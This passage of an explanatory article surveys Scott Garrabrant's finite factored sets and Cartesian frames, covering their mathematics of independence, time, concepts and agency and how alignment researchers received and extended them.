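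That answer has a problem, because symmetry often suggests a probability of one half. Garrabrant calls this a major obstacle to applying the theory to logical uncertainty, where he expects four equally likely possibilities to come up often. He has suggested adding symmetries to a factored set. For example, one could require that swapping any two positions in a string of five bits makes no difference, which would make the bits identically distributed as well as independent. He didn't expect the fundamental theorem to carry over unchanged.

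Another worry is about the word "before". Suppose one envelope contains the result of a coin toss, and a second contains the results of the same toss and a die roll. The question of what the first envelope contains is strictly before the same question about the second, because it depends on fewer facts. But neither envelope caused the contents of the other, and someone may have sealed the second one first. We therefore cannot infer from "before", in this sense, what would happen if we tampered with the first envelope.

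Garrabrant accepts this because he thinks a variable is nothing more than the information it carries. If X and X′ are exact copies, he sees no sense in asking which of them Y depends on. The question does make sense for someone who wants to know which envelope to open and alter, but that person also has to include the possible alterations in the model.

### Blue and grue

The same inference can show which of two concepts is more primitive. Suppose a symbol is either 0 or 1 and, independently, either blue or green. Following the philosopher Nelson Goodman, call it "grue" if it is a green 0 or a blue 1, and "bleen" if it is a blue 0 or a green 1. Number and grueness together describe a symbol as fully as number and colour do. However, number is independent of colour but generally not independent of grueness. Colour therefore comes before grueness, just as X came before Y. Garrabrant concludes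 that colour is the more primitive concept and grueness is derived from it.

This too fails if exactly half the symbols are blue, because number is then independent of grueness as well, and the statistics no longer give a reason to prefer colour. Garrabrant regards the example as a proof of concept. He speculated to Filan that the individual neurons of a neural network may be like grue, a poor choice of variables for describing what the network is computing.

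### Agents in a factored set

A factored set with two factors and a function to W is in effect a Cartesian frame, except that neither factor is marked as the agent. In factored sets, agents' choices are partitions like any others. Garrabrant's short definition of a subagent, in which morphisms factor through the larger agent, becomes the condition that D screens off C from the world W, meaning that C is a subagent of D if C is orthogonal to W given D. For example, a team's members might argue among themselves but affect the world only through the team's official decisions. Once we know the decisions D, learning what one member C argued tells us nothing more about W.

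The translation loses something because orthogonality is symmetric. One can swap C and W, although it is odd to call the world a subagent. Garrabrant did not want to restrict which partitions count as agents, and he admitted he was more confused than before about how to define an agent.

He also redefined observation. An agent A observes an event E if A is orthogonal to whether E holds, and A is orthogonal to W given that E does not hold. This means the agent can't affect E, and its choice makes no difference when E is false, so it can safely assume E is true. In a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, a coin lands tails and a reliable predictor asks the agent for money. Had the coin landed heads, the predictor would have paid the agent, but only if it expected the agent to hand over the money after tails. The agent can see the coin, but it does not observe tails in Garrabrant's sense, because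 its choice also matters if the coin lands heads.

### Factored space models

*Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) recasts the theory for causality researchers. It replaces partitions with random variables and starts from a finite set of outcomes that is already a product. Orthogonality becomes "structural independence", and the order of histories becomes "structural time".

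Their case against causal graphs rests on an example with an average. Take a list of measurements, their mean, and a variable Z equal to the mean plus some independent noise. Given the mean, Z is independent of the individual measurements. Z is also independent of the mean given the measurements, because the measurements determine the mean. In any causal graph, d-separation obeys a rule called intersection, which would then make Z independent of the measurements and the mean together. But Z depends on them, so no graph with these variables has d-separations that match the independences exactly. Structural independence doesn't obey the intersection rule, so it can represent both conditional independences and the dependence. The same problem with causal graphs arises whenever a model includes both fine details and a summary of them, such as the energies of gas particles and the temperature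 of the gas.

Garrabrant and colleagues also show how to turn any causal graph over finitely many discrete variables into a factored space. Each variable gets one factor for every combination of values its parents can take, and that factor determines the variable's value in that case. For a graph with one arrow from a bit X to a bit Y, the factors are X, the value Y takes if X is 0, and the value Y takes if X is 1. D-separation in the graph then coincides with structural independence, and "is an ancestor of" coincides with "is strictly before". The fundamental theorem therefore includes the classic result about d-separation as a special case and extends it to any function of the variables, such as X + Y.

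They also strengthen the theorem by showing that two variables are structurally independent if they are independent throughout some region of the possible distributions, however small. This makes the reply about fair coins precise, since X and X xor Y stop being independent under slight changes to the coins' biases.

### Infinite sets and decidability

All of this assumes finite sets. With infinitely many factors, a question may not have a smallest set of factors that determines it. For example, any tail of an infinite string of bits is enough to determine whether the string contains finitely many ones, however late the tail starts, but no bit belongs to every tail. The fundamental theorem also has a problem in the infinite case. If the bits are independent, at least one of the questions "are all the bits 0?" and "are all the bits 1?" has probability zero of being answered yes. The two questions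 are therefore independent in every such distribution, even though both seem to depend on every bit.

*A Theory of Structural Independence* (Mayer, 2024) settles a large part of the infinite case. Mayer, who also co-authored the paper on factored space models, proves the fundamental theorem for any family of independent variables, finite or infinite, but only relative to a reference distribution. The theorem then covers the distributions that assign probability zero to the same events as the reference distribution. This deals with the strings of bits, because a question whose answer is certain under the reference distribution has an empty history.

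A counterexample shows why some such restriction is needed. Mayer constructs a variable Z on a space with only two factors, both continuous. Each value of Z leaves at most four possible points, arranged in a rectangle, so the two factors pass Garrabrant's finite test for orthogonality given Z. But they are not conditionally independent given Z. With one choice of parameters, two events that concern different factors each have probability 32/63 given Z, so their joint probability would be about 0.258 if they were independent, but it is 0.254. Mayer proves that no single definition of history of this type works for all reference distributions at once. A version that uses a different kind of history and covers every distribution with independent factors remains a conjecture.

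The xor inference still holds in the extension. If a real-valued variable V₁ is structurally independent of V₁ + V₂, then the history of V₁ is contained in the history of V₂, and under mild conditions V₁ is an ancestor of V₂ in the causal graph.

Decidability is a separate problem. Garrabrant did not know whether an algorithm can always tell if a claim about time follows from a given list of orthogonality facts. A computer could search for a model in which the claim fails, but there are infinitely many models, so an unsuccessful search proves nothing without a bound on the size of the models that need checking. Such a bound would solve the problem, but neither Mayer nor the paper on factored space models gives one.

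## How readers judged the work and what was built on it

Garrabrant wrote in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* that he had found a new way of looking at his colleagues' work at MIRI, and that this perspective mattered more to him than the mathematics he used to express it.

Garrabrant described the perspective with an analogy from game theory. A game can be written as a tree of moves or as a table of complete strategies. Converting the tree to the table is easy. He wanted to do the reverse and recover who moved when, and who knew what, from the table alone.

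Garrabrant also hoped that a fair number of people on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, the linked websites where he published, would use Cartesian frames in their everyday research as readily as the "cybernetic" model, in which an agent and its environment exchange signals over time. He meant frames to replace that model eventually. The perspective reached some readers, but few of them did research with it.

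### Verdicts on the frames

Ben Pace, one of the people who run LessWrong, featured the first post on Cartesian frames there. He wrote that frames dealt with the confusions of embedded agency far better than the existing alternatives. In December 2021 he gave the post +9 in LessWrong's review of the best writing of 2020. *2020 review final voting* gives the scale as −9 to +9, so this was the highest possible vote.

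Pace's reason was philosophical, and partly personal. The post gave him a way to think about having more or less agency, in terms of which facts about the world he could force to be true. On this view, he had less agency the more he treated constraints as fixed. He missed the idea on his first few readings of the mathematics and understood it only after seeing some examples. He had rated the post lower in an early round of voting because he remembered the technical material but had forgotten the concepts. In his review, he doesn't mention any problem about AI that the frames had helped him with.

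Rohin Shah, who summarized AI safety research in his *Alignment Newsletter*, was also positive. He wrote that researchers had long discussed where to draw the line around an agent and could now compare different ways of drawing it. He singled out the account of observation. He already liked the idea that observing something means being able to base decisions on it, but it was new to him that the environment must then fully control the observed fact.

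He also warned readers not to expect a result that would let them look at a neural network and find agents in it. His own first example shows why. The atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, and the ice sheets melt or don't:

| | ice melts | ice doesn't melt |
|---|---|---|
| **trap sunlight** | hot | neutral |
| **don't trap it** | neutral | cool |

In Shah's example, the atmosphere can ensure that the world is at least neutral and can prevent a hot world, though it controls nothing. Shah chose the atmosphere because nobody should model it as an agent. The definitions still apply to it, so we can't use them to identify which parts of the world are agents. A frame describes the world from the perspective of something we have already decided to treat as making choices.

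Another commenter doubted that W could be the physical world in full detail. If every pair of options led to a different world, the frame would only record what each side chose, so an interesting frame needs some pairs to lead to the same world. But the microscopic laws of physics don't merge different states into one. W therefore has to be a simplified description, and the commenter asked what the advantage was of putting several frames on one W if someone had tailored that W to a particular agent.

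The point matters most for observation. The umbrella agent can see the weather only because its rows overlap. For example, "always carry an umbrella" and "carry one only if it rains" lead to the same world when it rains. If all the cells were different, no row could match part of another, and an agent with two or more options could observe only what was already certain. Garrabrant accepts that what an agent observes depends on the level of description, and part of his sequence shows this. The commenter guessed that the shared W was meant for comparing agents with their subagents, which is its main use in the later posts.

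Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, was less enthusiastic in a public question-and-answer session in April 2021. He said he sometimes found this kind of work helpful as a source of examples or as a way to understand a messy system. Logical induction, Garrabrant's earlier theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, had helped him more than Cartesian frames. But he would have much preferred researchers to work directly on the main problem and take up foundations when the need arose.

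Christiano was more excited about Vanessa Kosoy's work, which proves theorems about idealized learning agents, than about agent foundations. He was less excited about research that uses causal diagrams to find out what an agent has an incentive to influence than about either of these. He called all these opinions half-baked.

### Verdicts on factored sets

In a talk that MIRI published in 2021, Garrabrant said that, by his own taste, factored sets were about as exciting as logical induction.

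Factored sets drew less enthusiasm in LessWrong's review of 2021 than the frames had drawn from Pace. *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* reports that 238 people voted and that 149 of the 452 nominated posts received at least one review. Factored sets received one, from Oliver Habryka, who helps run the site. He had thought about them a lot over the past year or two but kept going back to Pearl's diagrams, and he wasn't sure why. He suspected the reason was the presentation, since combinatorics was among his least favorite branches of mathematics.

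Garrabrant admitted to Filan that he had the same habit, and still pictured one of Pearl's graphs when he thought about one of his own examples of inferring time. He called this a bad sign, but not a strong one, because the theory was new.

Habryka found the theory easier to get into through a comment Christiano had left under MIRI's transcript of the talk. Christiano started from an ordinary causal graph, where each variable is a function of its parents and its own random noise. A graph with three variables therefore involves six, counting the noise terms. A factored set keeps the independent sources of noise and drops the graph, so what we observe can be any function of the noise.

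Christiano thought that the name "finite factored sets" drew attention to the wrong difference from Pearl's approach, and that he would have understood the theory faster if Garrabrant had presented it with variables. Garrabrant agreed that an introduction for people who infer causal structure from data might start that way, as the paper on factored space models later did, but he would still discard the graphs afterwards.

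A commenter called cousin_it, who had raised the problem of the envelopes, pressed Garrabrant on what a scientist could conclude from an inferred "before". Garrabrant replied: "I don't have a great answer, which isn't a great sign." He did offer some consequences, for example that if X is before Y, anything useless for learning about Y is also useless for learning about X. This is a real conclusion, but it is about information and doesn't explain why the relation should be called time.

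The same commenter asked about the Game of Life, where Garrabrant's definition gives the expected order if the factors are the starting cells. The commenter wondered whether another factorization could put a later step before an earlier one. Garrabrant agreed that a large game has an "obnoxious number" of factorizations, each with its own "before". The example therefore shows that the definition gives a sensible answer once someone has chosen sensible factors. Those factors have to be inferred from data, and Garrabrant gave a partial answer about how. If the starting cells are independent and their probabilities have no special values, the cells at later steps generally aren't independent, which makes the starting state stand out.

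One reader also pointed out that statisticians already had a similar technique for two numerical variables. They predict Y from X with a straight line, and if the errors are independent of X, they take this as evidence that Y is downstream of X.

### What the category theory contributed

Garrabrant wanted someone more proficient in category theory to rewrite the material on Cartesian frames, but much of the sequence makes sense without category theory. The basic definitions of control and observation need only the matrix. Shah judges a foundational theory partly by whether he can explain its main results without difficult notation, and he thought the sequence did very well on that count. He skipped most of the proofs but could still reconstruct convincing arguments for many of the theorems.

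The exception was the general definition of a subagent, which Shah found so unintuitive that he left it out of his summary. Category theory was also most useful here, because it allowed one short sentence to cover both kinds of subagent. Garrabrant admitted to Filan that the definition was opaque, but he trusted it partly because it was so simple, and he later adapted it for factored sets. The categorical language seems to have been more useful for finding definitions than for explaining them.

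Garrabrant used category theory for Cartesian frames but wrote everything about factored sets in terms of finite sets. Filan, who declared category theory "objectively great", asked him why. Partitions translate easily into category theory, because a partition is what remains of a function when we ignore the names of its values and keep track only of which elements share a value. A partition presents a set as a disjoint union and a factorization presents it as a product, constructions that category theorists treat as mirror images. Filan also missed the pictures and had been confused by the nesting, since a factorization is a set of sets of sets.

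Garrabrant had in fact worked out much of the categorical version. He gave three reasons for not using it:

- He trusted his taste in category theory less, and kept changing things instead of finishing.
- Anyone who knows what a set is can follow most of the proofs, and he didn't want to add a prerequisite to a theory that had almost none.
- He took the absence of his sequence from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences as an objective sign of novelty, and the sequence belonged to combinatorics.

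He expected the categorical version to be attractive and sketched part of it for Filan. To find out whether two questions are orthogonal given some fact, we merge as few factors as possible until the fact restricts each factor separately. Then we check whether the two questions depend on any common factor. Suppose we learn that coins a and b match. This fact restricts the coins jointly, so we merge them into a single factor with four values, two of which remain possible. Both coins now depend on the merged factor, so they are not orthogonal, while a third coin c remains orthogonal to each. The usual definition of conditional history gives the same answer.

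Several commenters posted categorical sketches of their own, but the best-received follow-up was *Finite Factored Sets in Pictures*, which Magdalena Wache published in December 2022. The LessWrong page that collects posts about MIRI's talk and related work lists it with 189 points, against 157 for Garrabrant's original. Filan had missed both a categorical treatment and pictures, and readers seem to have wanted the pictures more. Wache later became a co-author of the paper on factored space models.

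### Who used the frames, and how

Ramana Kumar worked most closely with the theorems. He formalized Cartesian frames in HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof by computer. In the discussion at Garrabrant's May 2021 talk, Kumar said he was doing the same for factored sets, according to MIRI's annotated transcript.

The categorical language caused Kumar a difficulty because his formalization required the frames over W to form a set. They can't form one if A may be any set, because one could then build a different frame for every set of frames, and Cantor proved that every set has more subsets than elements. Kumar asked whether he could use only finite frames. Garrabrant had mostly imagined finite cases and thought that little would be lost. Infinite frames might matter later, for agents that choose among all possible probabilities of acting one way or another.

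In February 2021 Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, described a category of what he called generalised models and showed how to see Cartesian frames as examples of them. He used Garrabrant's definition of the frames but didn't apply the results about control or subagents.

Andrew Critch, whom Garrabrant had thanked for conversations that helped shape Cartesian frames, took up the idea in his 2022 posts on "boundaries", two of which link to the frames. Critch thought that utility theory lacked a concept of the boundary between a system and its surroundings, which is close to Garrabrant's question about where an agent ends. But his definition uses directed Markov blankets, which come from probability theory, instead of Chu spaces. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens off the inside of a system from the outside.

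Garrabrant and the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild prove theorems about frames in a joint paper, but Garrabrant's involvement means it doesn't count as independent use of his idea.

Another reader proposed using Cartesian frames in AI safety to distinguish goals about the world from goals that are only about an agent's own inputs. An agent whose goal is always to feel happy would not object to tampering with its own feelings, but someone who wants to cure a disease would not be satisfied with the false belief that she had cured it. The distinction depends on where the line between agent and environment runs, so the reader thought frames might make it precise, but was not sure that this would work.

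More than fifty posts and comments link to *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the latest from November 2025. About a quarter are Garrabrant's own, and many of the others are announcements, reviews or passing remarks. People kept citing the frames, but the research community he had hoped for did not form around them.

People built somewhat more on factored sets than on Cartesian frames. Garrabrant had given Filan a list of projects for other people, and Mayer's work on the infinite case covers a large part of one of them.

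### The case for relevance to AI risk

Filan asked how factored sets might reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. Garrabrant answered that most of the benefit would come from being less confused about agency. Sometimes he felt that the work wouldn't help and that he should do something else. At other times he looked at more practical questions and got stuck on the same points he was trying to clear up in the abstract.

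Garrabrant's first example was myopia, which Evan Hubinger had been studying. A myopic AI system pursues only near-term results, so it might be safer because it doesn't make long-range plans. Garrabrant said that thinking about myopia made him want better notions of time and of the boundary between agent and environment. Filan suggested simply using physical time and building a system that cares only about the next ten seconds. Garrabrant replied that we generally can't tell what a system is optimizing for by looking at it, so we couldn't check that we had succeeded. He then conceded that the thought he had been remembering was about counterfactuals and boundaries, and hardly about time. Myopia is therefore a weak argument for factored sets in particular, since the problem he described was that we can't read a system's goals.

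Garrabrant thought the strongest case involved concepts. People who oversee an AI system would like to know which concepts it uses, and the example of blue and grue suggests that statistics can show which of two concepts is more basic. Filan objected that finding good concepts is a different problem from finding the concepts that a particular system uses. The two are the same only if the system's concepts are good by this standard. Garrabrant answered with his speculation that neurons may be like grue, and Filan agreed that the methods people used to find concepts in networks seemed makeshift. But Garrabrant didn't expect anyone to apply his mathematics directly. The idea was a side effect of his work on embedded agency.

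An example from Rohin Shah's newsletter on factored sets shows a problem that remained. Six menu items (chai, caesar salad, lasagna, lava cake, sprite and strawberry sorbet) can be factored by kind (drink, savoury or dessert) and temperature, or by first letter and number of words. Shah suggested that the choice might depend on what we want to know. If we care whether something needs a glass, for example, kind and temperature are more useful. Garrabrant's method would instead look for independence in the data. But if people order all six equally often, kind is independent of temperature and first letter is independent of number of words, so the data give no reason to prefer either factorization, as in the problem of the fair coins.

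Shah liked the aim. Neural networks learn their own features, while existing theories of causal inference assume that somebody supplies them, so a theory that can compare different sets of features might connect the two. But he wrote that, apart from a few small examples of causal inference, nobody had yet applied factored sets to the problems that motivated them, such as learned features and embedded agency.

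Garrabrant had an idea for embedded agency, though he told Filan it was only a vague hope. He had liked to say that agency is a kind of time travel, because an agent's predictions let the future influence the past. For instance, a person drives to the store because she is going to eat later. A factored set has one order of time overall and may have another once we condition on some fact. Garrabrant wondered whether agents are the places where such orders disagree.

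MIRI gave up on this line of research three years later, when its Agent Foundations team left. Garrabrant kept working on factored sets, and the paper on factored space models came out that same year.
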